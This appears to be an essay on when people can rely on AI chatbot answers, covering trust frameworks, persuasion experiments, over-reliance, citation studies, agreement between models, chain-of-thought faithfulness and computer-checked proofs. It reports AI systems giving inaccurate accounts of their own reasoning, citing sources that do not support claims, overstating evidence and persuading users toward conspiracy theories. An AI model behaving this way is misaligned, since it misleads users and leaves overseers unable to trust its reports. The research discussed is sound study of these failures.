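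Löschke also prefers, at least for AI, to add a credible model's answer to a person's other evidence, because people would lose control of their decisions if the answer replaced their own reasons for or against a claim. Some philosophers hold that an expert's word should replace a layperson's reasons in this way. Löschke's view, like Pritchard's, rules out believing something simply because a model returned it, but for a different reason. It is less useful to a patient who knows nothing else about lithium, since the chatbot's answer may be her only evidence.

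### What a trustworthy model would have to show

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research keep the word "trustworthy" but define it by what a system does. They require competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

Besides scoring well on tests of facts, a competent model should be able to distinguish an established fact from an inference, an opinion or a guess, and to explain why experts disagree. Its answers should also stay consistent as the facts change. Marchal and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model given the news that there is a new pope also updates its answers about the Catholic Church's views. A model that uses information from other AI systems should check how credible those systems are.

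Falsifiability means that other people can find out where the model went wrong. The model should be able to list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources and state what would overturn its conclusion. These explanations have to match how the model reached its answer, and the step-by-step reasoning that models write out often doesn't.

Marchal and colleagues hold that a system that reliably behaves truthfully, with humility about what it knows and a readiness to revise, does the same job as a virtuous person, whatever its internal states are. Baier would not call that trustworthiness. Pritchard describes a careless tax adviser who does good work only because his boss checks it. His clients can rely on him without trusting him. A model trained to behave honestly may be in the same position, but its users may have all they need if it still behaves honestly when nobody is checking.

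Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask when a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output in high-stakes work. They derive three conditions from two features of trustworthy human sources, competence and attention to the audience. The first condition is humility, because competence includes knowing one's limits. The other two come from attention to the audience. Access means that users can inspect and challenge an answer, and resistance to epistemic injustice means that the system takes people seriously as knowers, whoever they are. They argue that all three conditions are necessary, so doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another.

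Access requires more than links, as legal research tools show. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which three commercial tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. In some of these errors, the tool cited a real decision that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly find out that a case doesn't exist, but she may have to read a real one closely to see that it is irrelevant.

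Declining to answer helps users only if they understand why the system declined. AVA-AI, a tool for development researchers, declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on, and users concluded that it wasn't much good. After its library grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10% of questions, and users began to see a refusal as a judgment about the evidence.

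The third condition is the most controversial. Treating some users unfairly is a serious fault in a chatbot, but a patient can still have good grounds for believing its correct, well-supported answer about lithium. The unfairness does affect her grounds when she is the one who gets the worse answer. The IatroBench benchmark presented 22 clinical cases to five models, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's, and the doctor's version got more complete guidance. In one case, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional.

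Both frameworks describe what a system should be like more than how to test it, but researchers could measure several of the properties:

| Property | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Ask one question many times in different wordings and count the false answers |
| Up-to-date competence | Change a fact in the sources and see whether related answers change too |
| Humility | Compare stated confidence with the evidence, then see whether warnings survive a user's challenge |
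| Access | Time how long pharmacists take to find out whether a cited page supports the answer |
| Equal treatment | Ask the same medical question as a doctor and as a patient |

The results also depend on who grades the answers. On IatroBench, a language model used as a grader found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the answers that a physician had rated harmful. None of these tests could detect good will, so they can show that people have reason to rely on a model but not that it deserves trust in Baier's sense.

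### Did the arguments or trust change people's minds?

How people respond to chatbots is a separate question from how they should respond. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

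An AI may be able to talk people out of conspiracy theories because they think it is neutral and trust it more than they would a person. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a follow-up study by Esther Boissin and colleagues that tested this explanation. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief with GPT-4o. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert", which many took to mean a person. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and about 6 for the other beliefs, whichever label people saw.

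A more human tone made no measurable difference either. Heersmink and colleagues argue that the more human a chatbot seems, the more people tend to trust it, and that features such as the pronoun "I" encourage this. The experiment measured changes in belief, not trust, so it doesn't refute them, but it suggests that a human manner adds little when a chatbot presents detailed arguments.

Boissin concludes that the arguments persuaded people, and that a person with the same facts could probably have done as well. Another experiment, reported by Costello and colleagues in *Just the Facts* (2025), supports this. The effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts and evidence.

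But trust may still have played a part in these results. People may trust an AI and an expert about equally, in which case swapping the labels would change nothing. Boissin's team plans to test a source that participants have reason to distrust, which would be more informative. Arguments are also hard to separate from trust. An argument against a conspiracy theory consists largely of claims about documents, dates and engineering that the listener can't check during the conversation. She can judge whether the conclusion follows from these claims, but she has to take most of them on the chatbot's word. In Nguyen's sense, she trusts the chatbot about the premises even if she questions its conclusion.

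Later work suggests that people are not very good at telling when those premises are false. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. So accurate arguments have an advantage if the model has to stick to them, but participants could not filter out inaccurate ones themselves.

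### Relying too much

Researchers usually say that people over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong advice. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) with reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and it looks much like the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes. Relying on the chatbot was not obviously foolish, since one that was right often enough would have helped more than it harmed.

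Expertise doesn't fully protect people from following bad advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who saw only sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors on three cases averaged 73.3%. Because the trial had no group that worked without AI, some of that gap may come from lacking good advice on those three cases rather than from following bad advice.

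Laypeople face a harder task. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people medical answers written by doctors or by an older OpenAI model. Participants could not reliably tell the two kinds of answer apart, and they found even the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors'.

These studies compare people's behaviour with the right answer but don't examine their reasons. Karnatak and colleagues point out that someone can accept a correct answer after examining the evidence or just because the interface made it easy. They also describe "misinformed deference", in which a careful user pays attention to misleading signs of reliability, such as a high confidence score with little basis. Slowing such a user down will not help if she spends the extra time looking at the same score.

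How much people rely on a model depends partly on what the interface shows them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also supplied sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

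## How a reader can check which outputs to believe

In *On Trusting Wikipedia* (2009), Magnus described five methods people use to decide whether to believe claims they find online. A reader can consider a source's authority, its style, how plausible the content is, whether the source is right about things the reader already knows, and whether other sources agree. Magnus has since argued that all five work badly or only partly for chatbots. The main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5, between its release in late 2022 and the end of 2023, when it could not look anything up. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, and much more evidence about them is now available.

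### Authority and track records

People tend to accept claims from established sources and discount those from disreputable ones. Magnus holds that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for the truth. Others dispute this, but Magnus also gives a more practical reason for doubt. Accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing their chatbots.

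A reader learns little about a particular legal answer from hearing that AI is good or bad at law, because accuracy varies by model and by area of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average across models was 81% in labour law but 71% in procedural and administrative law.

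A product can also change while its name stays the same. The startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The exact figures are uncertain because Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors, and Oumi graded the answers with its own AI model. Still, a user who formed an opinion of AI Overviews in October was using a different system by February.

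A chatbot can have a track record, which is one of the usual reasons to treat a source as an authority. The record covers only one version of the chatbot and one kind of question, so a patient asking about drug interactions would need to find the record for that version and topic.

### Whether citations support the claims

When a chatbot links to a source, the reader can rely on the source's authority instead of the chatbot's, but only if the source exists and supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats nonexistent sources and sources that don't support the claim as separate problems. Invented court decisions are an example of the first. The second is harder to spot because the link leads to a real page.

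In the largest study of AI answers about news, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they are pressing regulators to act, but they also know their subject well.

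Later figures for Google's AI Overviews seem to conflict. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the cited pages failed to support 11% of 98,020 claims from March and April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi found that the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers in February, up from 37% in October, so Google's answers had become harder to verify even as they became more accurate.

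Part of the gap between 11% and 56% may arise because one study counted claims and the other counted whole answers. If each claim had an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the rest, about 56% of answers with seven claims would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89⁷ ≈ 0.56). The studies also used different questions and may have used different standards for support.

The Decoder gives examples of what readers might find when they open the links. Asked about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system found the right website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. A reader could correct that answer by opening the link. In another case, the system gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum and linked to a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Karnatak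 and colleagues argue that users should also be able to find out why a system selected a source. That would help in the second case, where the reader has to decide which of the three pages to believe.

Longer reports have more serious problems. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a report with links. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. The method may make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers' software applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the link may not have been meant to cover. A language model then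 judged whether the pages supported the sentences, although people reviewed a sample of its judgments.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were still relevant, so a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is accurate.

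A citation can also support only part of a claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a conclusion "smoothed" if it is stronger or broader than the cited evidence allows. In one of its examples, a report concluded that one image-generation method was more promising than another. A cited paper found that people preferred the first method's results, but a table in the same paper showed that method scoring worse than the other on a different test.

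To measure smoothing, they had one AI agent search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. They tested seven systems on four sets of questions, and in every case at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more, which they consider materially misleading. The share was about a quarter for GPT 5.6 Sol, about half for Claude Opus 5.5 and around nine tenths for Gemini Deep Research. An agent told to look for objections will usually find some, so the scores may overstate the smoothing, but that alone can't explain such large differences between systems. One system, GPT 5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

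Smoothing matters for the lithium sentence because it may remove the word "can". A source may report that ibuprofen raised lithium levels in some patients and hardly at all in others. If a chatbot drops "can" and cites that source, the citation is genuine but doesn't support so strong a claim.

Citations are the most useful addition to chatbots since Magnus wrote, because they give readers something to check. But most readers don't check. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

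### Style and plausible content

Magnus's claim that fluent expert prose is no sign of a chatbot's reliability has held up well. Manrique and colleagues also had the 15 models write answers to 737 legal questions. They scored how directly each answer addressed the question and, separately, how well its facts matched an answer written by legal experts. Models that scored higher on directness tended to score lower on factual match, with a rank correlation of −0.46. The study therefore gives no evidence that a direct answer is more reliable. It doesn't establish that a direct answer is less reliable either, because a correlation of that size could easily be chance with only 15 models.

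The third method is to ask whether the content itself is plausible. Magnus accepts that readers can use it to reject answers. The example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a view in the philosophy of science whose name occurs in only a handful of papers. According to ChatGPT's output, the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see that this is wrong without knowing the thesis, because the second and third names should be Rudner and Douglas.

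Magnus thinks readers can't accept a chatbot's answer just because it is plausible. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible and little depends on it, that may be reason enough to believe her. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot distinguish asserting from guessing, so it doesn't warn readers when a plausible sentence is only a guess. Some models now decline to answer when they are unsure, which weakens this argument, but a plausible answer can still be a guess.

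Even the negative use has become less effective, because the errors that remain are harder to spot. When someone asked which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google's system found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. Both are real rivers, and only someone who knew the area would have noticed the mistake. In the Colombian study, about half of the legal rules that models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong rules or did not exist, and a layperson would have trouble telling a wrong article number from a right one.

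Rejecting whatever sounds implausible can also be a mistake. Most mathematicians would have been suspicious of a message saying that a chatbot had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but the counterexample was real. A surprising claim needs more checking, and how much more depends on how easy it is to check. For a patient who doesn't know how the kidneys handle lithium, "raises" and "lowers" are equally plausible, so judging by plausibility doesn't help her determine the direction of the effect.

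### Testing a chatbot on familiar ground

The fourth method is to test a source on things the reader already knows and, if it does well, to believe it about things she doesn't. Magnus calls this calibration, a word that can also mean how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. The method works with an ordinary source because the source's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does.

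Magnus's questions to ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis show how the method can fail. When Magnus asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. The thesis is related to the argument from inductive risk, widely discussed by philosophers, which is roughly that scientists should demand more evidence when a mistake would be worse. When Magnus asked first about inductive risk and then about its relationship to the thesis, ChatGPT returned several paragraphs. The answer about inductive risk could be quite good even when the answer about the thesis was completely wrong, so a reader who knew about inductive risk and judged the second answer by the first would have been misled.

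Two things went wrong in that conversation. The earlier question made a false answer more likely, since a model's output depends on the whole conversation. Asking in a new chat avoids this. The second problem is harder to avoid because the subjects a reader already knows are often ones many people have written about, and models are also most reliable on those. She therefore tests the chatbot on subjects it handles well, then relies on it for subjects it may handle badly. This mismatch is systematic, so the usual argument for calibration does not apply.

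Testing can still help a reader compare chatbots. In the Colombian study, Manrique and colleagues found that the models that did best in one area of law were mostly the best in the others too. Scores on the multiple-choice questions also closely predicted which models would write the most accurate answers (rank correlation 0.94). So a lawyer who tests two chatbots on contracts has some evidence about which will do better on tax. Magnus's claim that reliability on one topic is little indication of what happens next is too pessimistic about such comparisons.

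A model's score on written answers is a better guide to how far to believe any one of them than its score on multiple-choice questions. The best models got about 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model averaged more than 0.45 out of 1 for the accuracy of its written answers. An answer could lose points for omitting something the expert had included, so a score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were correct. Still, someone who had tested the models only with multiple-choice questions would have expected much more accurate written answers.

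The difficulty of a question is also a poor guide to whether a model will answer it correctly. The models in the Colombian study did better on questions of medium complexity than on simpler or more complex ones. The simplest questions included which authority is competent to decide a matter, which a model either has learned or has not. A good discussion of a difficult case is therefore weak evidence that a model has such basic facts right, even though we usually assume that a person who can answer hard questions about a subject can answer the easy ones.

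The best test uses questions very close to the one that matters, including some whose correct answer is "no". If a patient asked only about dangerous drug combinations, a chatbot that warned about every combination would get a perfect score.

### What agreement between models is worth

Sampling, the fifth method, means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus gives two reasons why it fails. Asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking one chatbot once. And if the reader also consults traditional sources, there seems to be no reason to consult the chatbot at all.

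When two models make independent errors, an answer they agree on is more likely to be right than an answer from either one alone. Suppose each model correctly answers 80 out of 100 questions with four options, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. On average, both models are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4. They choose the same wrong option on a third of those 4, or about 1.3. They therefore agree on about 65.3 questions and are right on 64 of them, which is 98%.

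Now suppose the second model gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, which is 12 out of 20. If the second is right on the other 8, then 72 of its 80 right answers are on questions the first also gets right. The two models agree on 84 questions and are right on 72 of them, or 86%. That is still better than the 80% for one model, but an agreed answer is now wrong one time in seven instead of one time in fifty.

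In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance. Among a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

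The 60% from Kim and colleagues covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 60% in the example covers every question that one model gets wrong, including those the other gets right. To use their figure, a reader also needs to know how often models go wrong on the same questions. The table gives the results under four assumptions about two models that are each right 80% of the time.

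| Assumption | Both right, per 100 questions | Same wrong answer, per 100 questions | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options | 64 | 1.3 | 98% |
| Independent errors, but 60% of joint errors match | 64 | 2.4 | 96% |
| The second model is wrong on half of the first one's errors, and 60% of joint errors match | 70 | 6 | 92% |
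| The second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors | 72 | 12 | 86% |

The third assumption is probably more realistic than the first two, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had announced any connection between them. As models improve, the errors they still make may increasingly be the same ones.

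Later results depend heavily on the subject. In the Colombian study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues took a majority vote of all 15 models, which was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model. Four of the 15 models beat the vote, so voting helped anyone who didn't know which models were best. The paper nevertheless concludes that voting does not help, since the best single model was right on 90.5%.

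Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, obtained better results in mathematics. One model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Choosing its most frequent answer gave 11 correct answers, and having a model score the solutions gave 9. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of models from different families, each of which had solved the problem separately, gave 17. This was the most that choosing among the 12 solutions could achieve, because the other 13 problems had no correct solution among them.

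Agreement still fails when every model makes the same mistake. If M models take part, Liu calculates how often this happens as

P(all agree on one wrong answer) = P(all M are wrong) × sᴹ

where s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose four models are all wrong on 10% of the questions. If s is 0.6, they agree on a wrong answer to about 1.3% of all questions, and if s is 0.9, to about 6.6%. In Liu's tests the actual rate was zero on the competition problems, 3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14% on a broad test of knowledge. An error in a long calculation can lead to any of hundreds of numbers, so two models that go wrong will seldom get the same one. A common misconception leads everyone to the same answer.

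For the same reason, agreement between models is weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. If the only options are that ibuprofen raises or lowers lithium levels, two models that are both wrong must agree. With independent errors and 80% accuracy, they would both be right on 64 out of 100 such questions and both wrong on 4, so an agreed answer would be right 94% of the time instead of 98%.

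Asking the same model again is much weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 computer science students who had drawn 50 answers to each question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version repeated itself less often, and its repeated answers were wrong less often. Shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from an answer's position in the list. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would get more of the questions right. But repeating an answer shows only that the model tends to give it, and a model can tend to give a wrong answer.

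Magnus is therefore mostly right about asking one chatbot several times but too pessimistic about asking different ones. Checking a claim is also much easier than finding it, so a chatbot can be useful even to a reader who has traditional sources, contrary to the other objection. A patient with a new prescription may not know which of her medicines to ask about, but once a chatbot has named ibuprofen, she can look for it in the leaflet. But if she asks two chatbots and both found their answer on the same web page, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the page itself.

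### Asking for reasons

Besides using Magnus's five methods, readers can ask a chatbot why they should believe its answer. A person's reply to that question may reveal how she arrived at her belief. Several experiments have tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it arrived at its answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasons for choosing it. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed such biases, and only one mentioned the bias.

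In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail was not evidence that an explanation was faithful.

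In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with the model's own explanation. One group of internal features estimated the sum roughly while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described works, but the model had not used that method.

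Despite these results, written reasoning can be useful evidence of how a model reached an answer, especially when the problem is too hard to solve without it. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reported similar experiments with clues that took several steps to use, and the models almost always wrote out the steps, apparently because they couldn't manage without them. A model can say whether two common drugs interact without writing out any steps, so the reasoning it gives for that answer is weaker evidence.

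For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model's stated reasons are faithful to how it reached its answer. If a chatbot gives ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys as its reason, the patient can check this against a drug interaction database. If the explanation is true, it supports the answer even if the model reached that answer some other way. Faithfulness matters when the reason is about the model itself, as in "I checked the current leaflet". The patient can't confirm this from the sentence alone, but many chatbots display a record of their searches that she can check.

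### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes check a result instead of taking the author's word for it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed a day later.

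A proof in Lean is a series of steps written precisely enough for a program to check. The program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and results already accepted. The part that does the final checking is small enough for people to examine, and other programmers have written separate checkers that can confirm its results. Confident wording has no effect on the check. If a model produced a thousand faulty proofs and one good one, the checker would reject the thousand. A reader can therefore believe a proof that passes without knowing whether the model is reliable, sincere or capable of asserting anything.

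The checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wanted a theorem about all whole numbers greater than 2, but by mistake also required them to be less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the checker would accept a very short proof of almost anything about them. Real mismatches are more subtle. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0 if both are typed as natural numbers, because that type has no negatives. A statement that uses subtraction carelessly may mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. Someone who understands both the mathematics and the language has to read the statement and its definitions, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof. Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses, which reveals whether its author has assumed something that should have been proved.

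Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) shows how much reading a computer-checked proof can save. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof, written by many mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages. Most people who used the result had to take specialists' word for it. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had written in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The agents' checked output thus gave readers a reason to believe what people had written, and in places to correct it.

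People who hear about these proofs no longer have to trust the model's own claim that its proof is correct, but most will still depend on testimony that someone ran the checker and that experts read the formal statement. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can rerun the check, and the people who vouch for the statement can be named and questioned.

Few subjects allow this kind of check. A proof checker could confirm that a conclusion about lithium follows from premises about kidneys, but not that the premises are true. For that, a reader has to rely on blood tests and on the people who carried them out and reported them.

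### Checking the lithium sentence

A patient who reads "Ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood" in a chat window can ignore the sentence's style when deciding whether to believe it. How plausible it sounds helps her little unless she knows some pharmacology. If she knows how ibuprofen affects the kidneys, she can see that the claim fits what she knows, but she should make sure that knowledge didn't come from the same chatbot.

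Suppose a woman who takes lithium has asked a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. She could test the chatbot with the leaflet that came with her lithium. In a new chat, she might ask about several medicines the leaflet warns against and a few her pharmacist has said are safe. If the chatbot sorts them correctly, she has some reason to believe its answer about ibuprofen.

Asking another company's chatbot "Does ibuprofen raise lithium levels?" would provide some further evidence, but the question has only two likely answers and both models probably learned from much the same literature. It would be better to ask both chatbots "Which painkillers should someone on lithium avoid?", because that question doesn't suggest an answer and they are less likely to name the same painkiller by accident than to agree on a yes.

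The most useful check is to open the source. If the chatbot links to a regulator's page or a drug interaction database, she can look for the word "ibuprofen" and see whether the page describes a rise or a fall, and whether it says "can" or "always does". She can check the leaflet for her own brand without a link. Once she finds ibuprofen in its list of medicines, she is relying on the manufacturer and the regulator, and the chatbot has only told her where to look.

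The same search may turn up nothing if she asks about a rare medicine. A combination may be unsafe even if the leaflet doesn't mention it, and two chatbots may both answer "no known interaction" only because neither found any information about it. In that case she should ask the pharmacist before taking the medicine.
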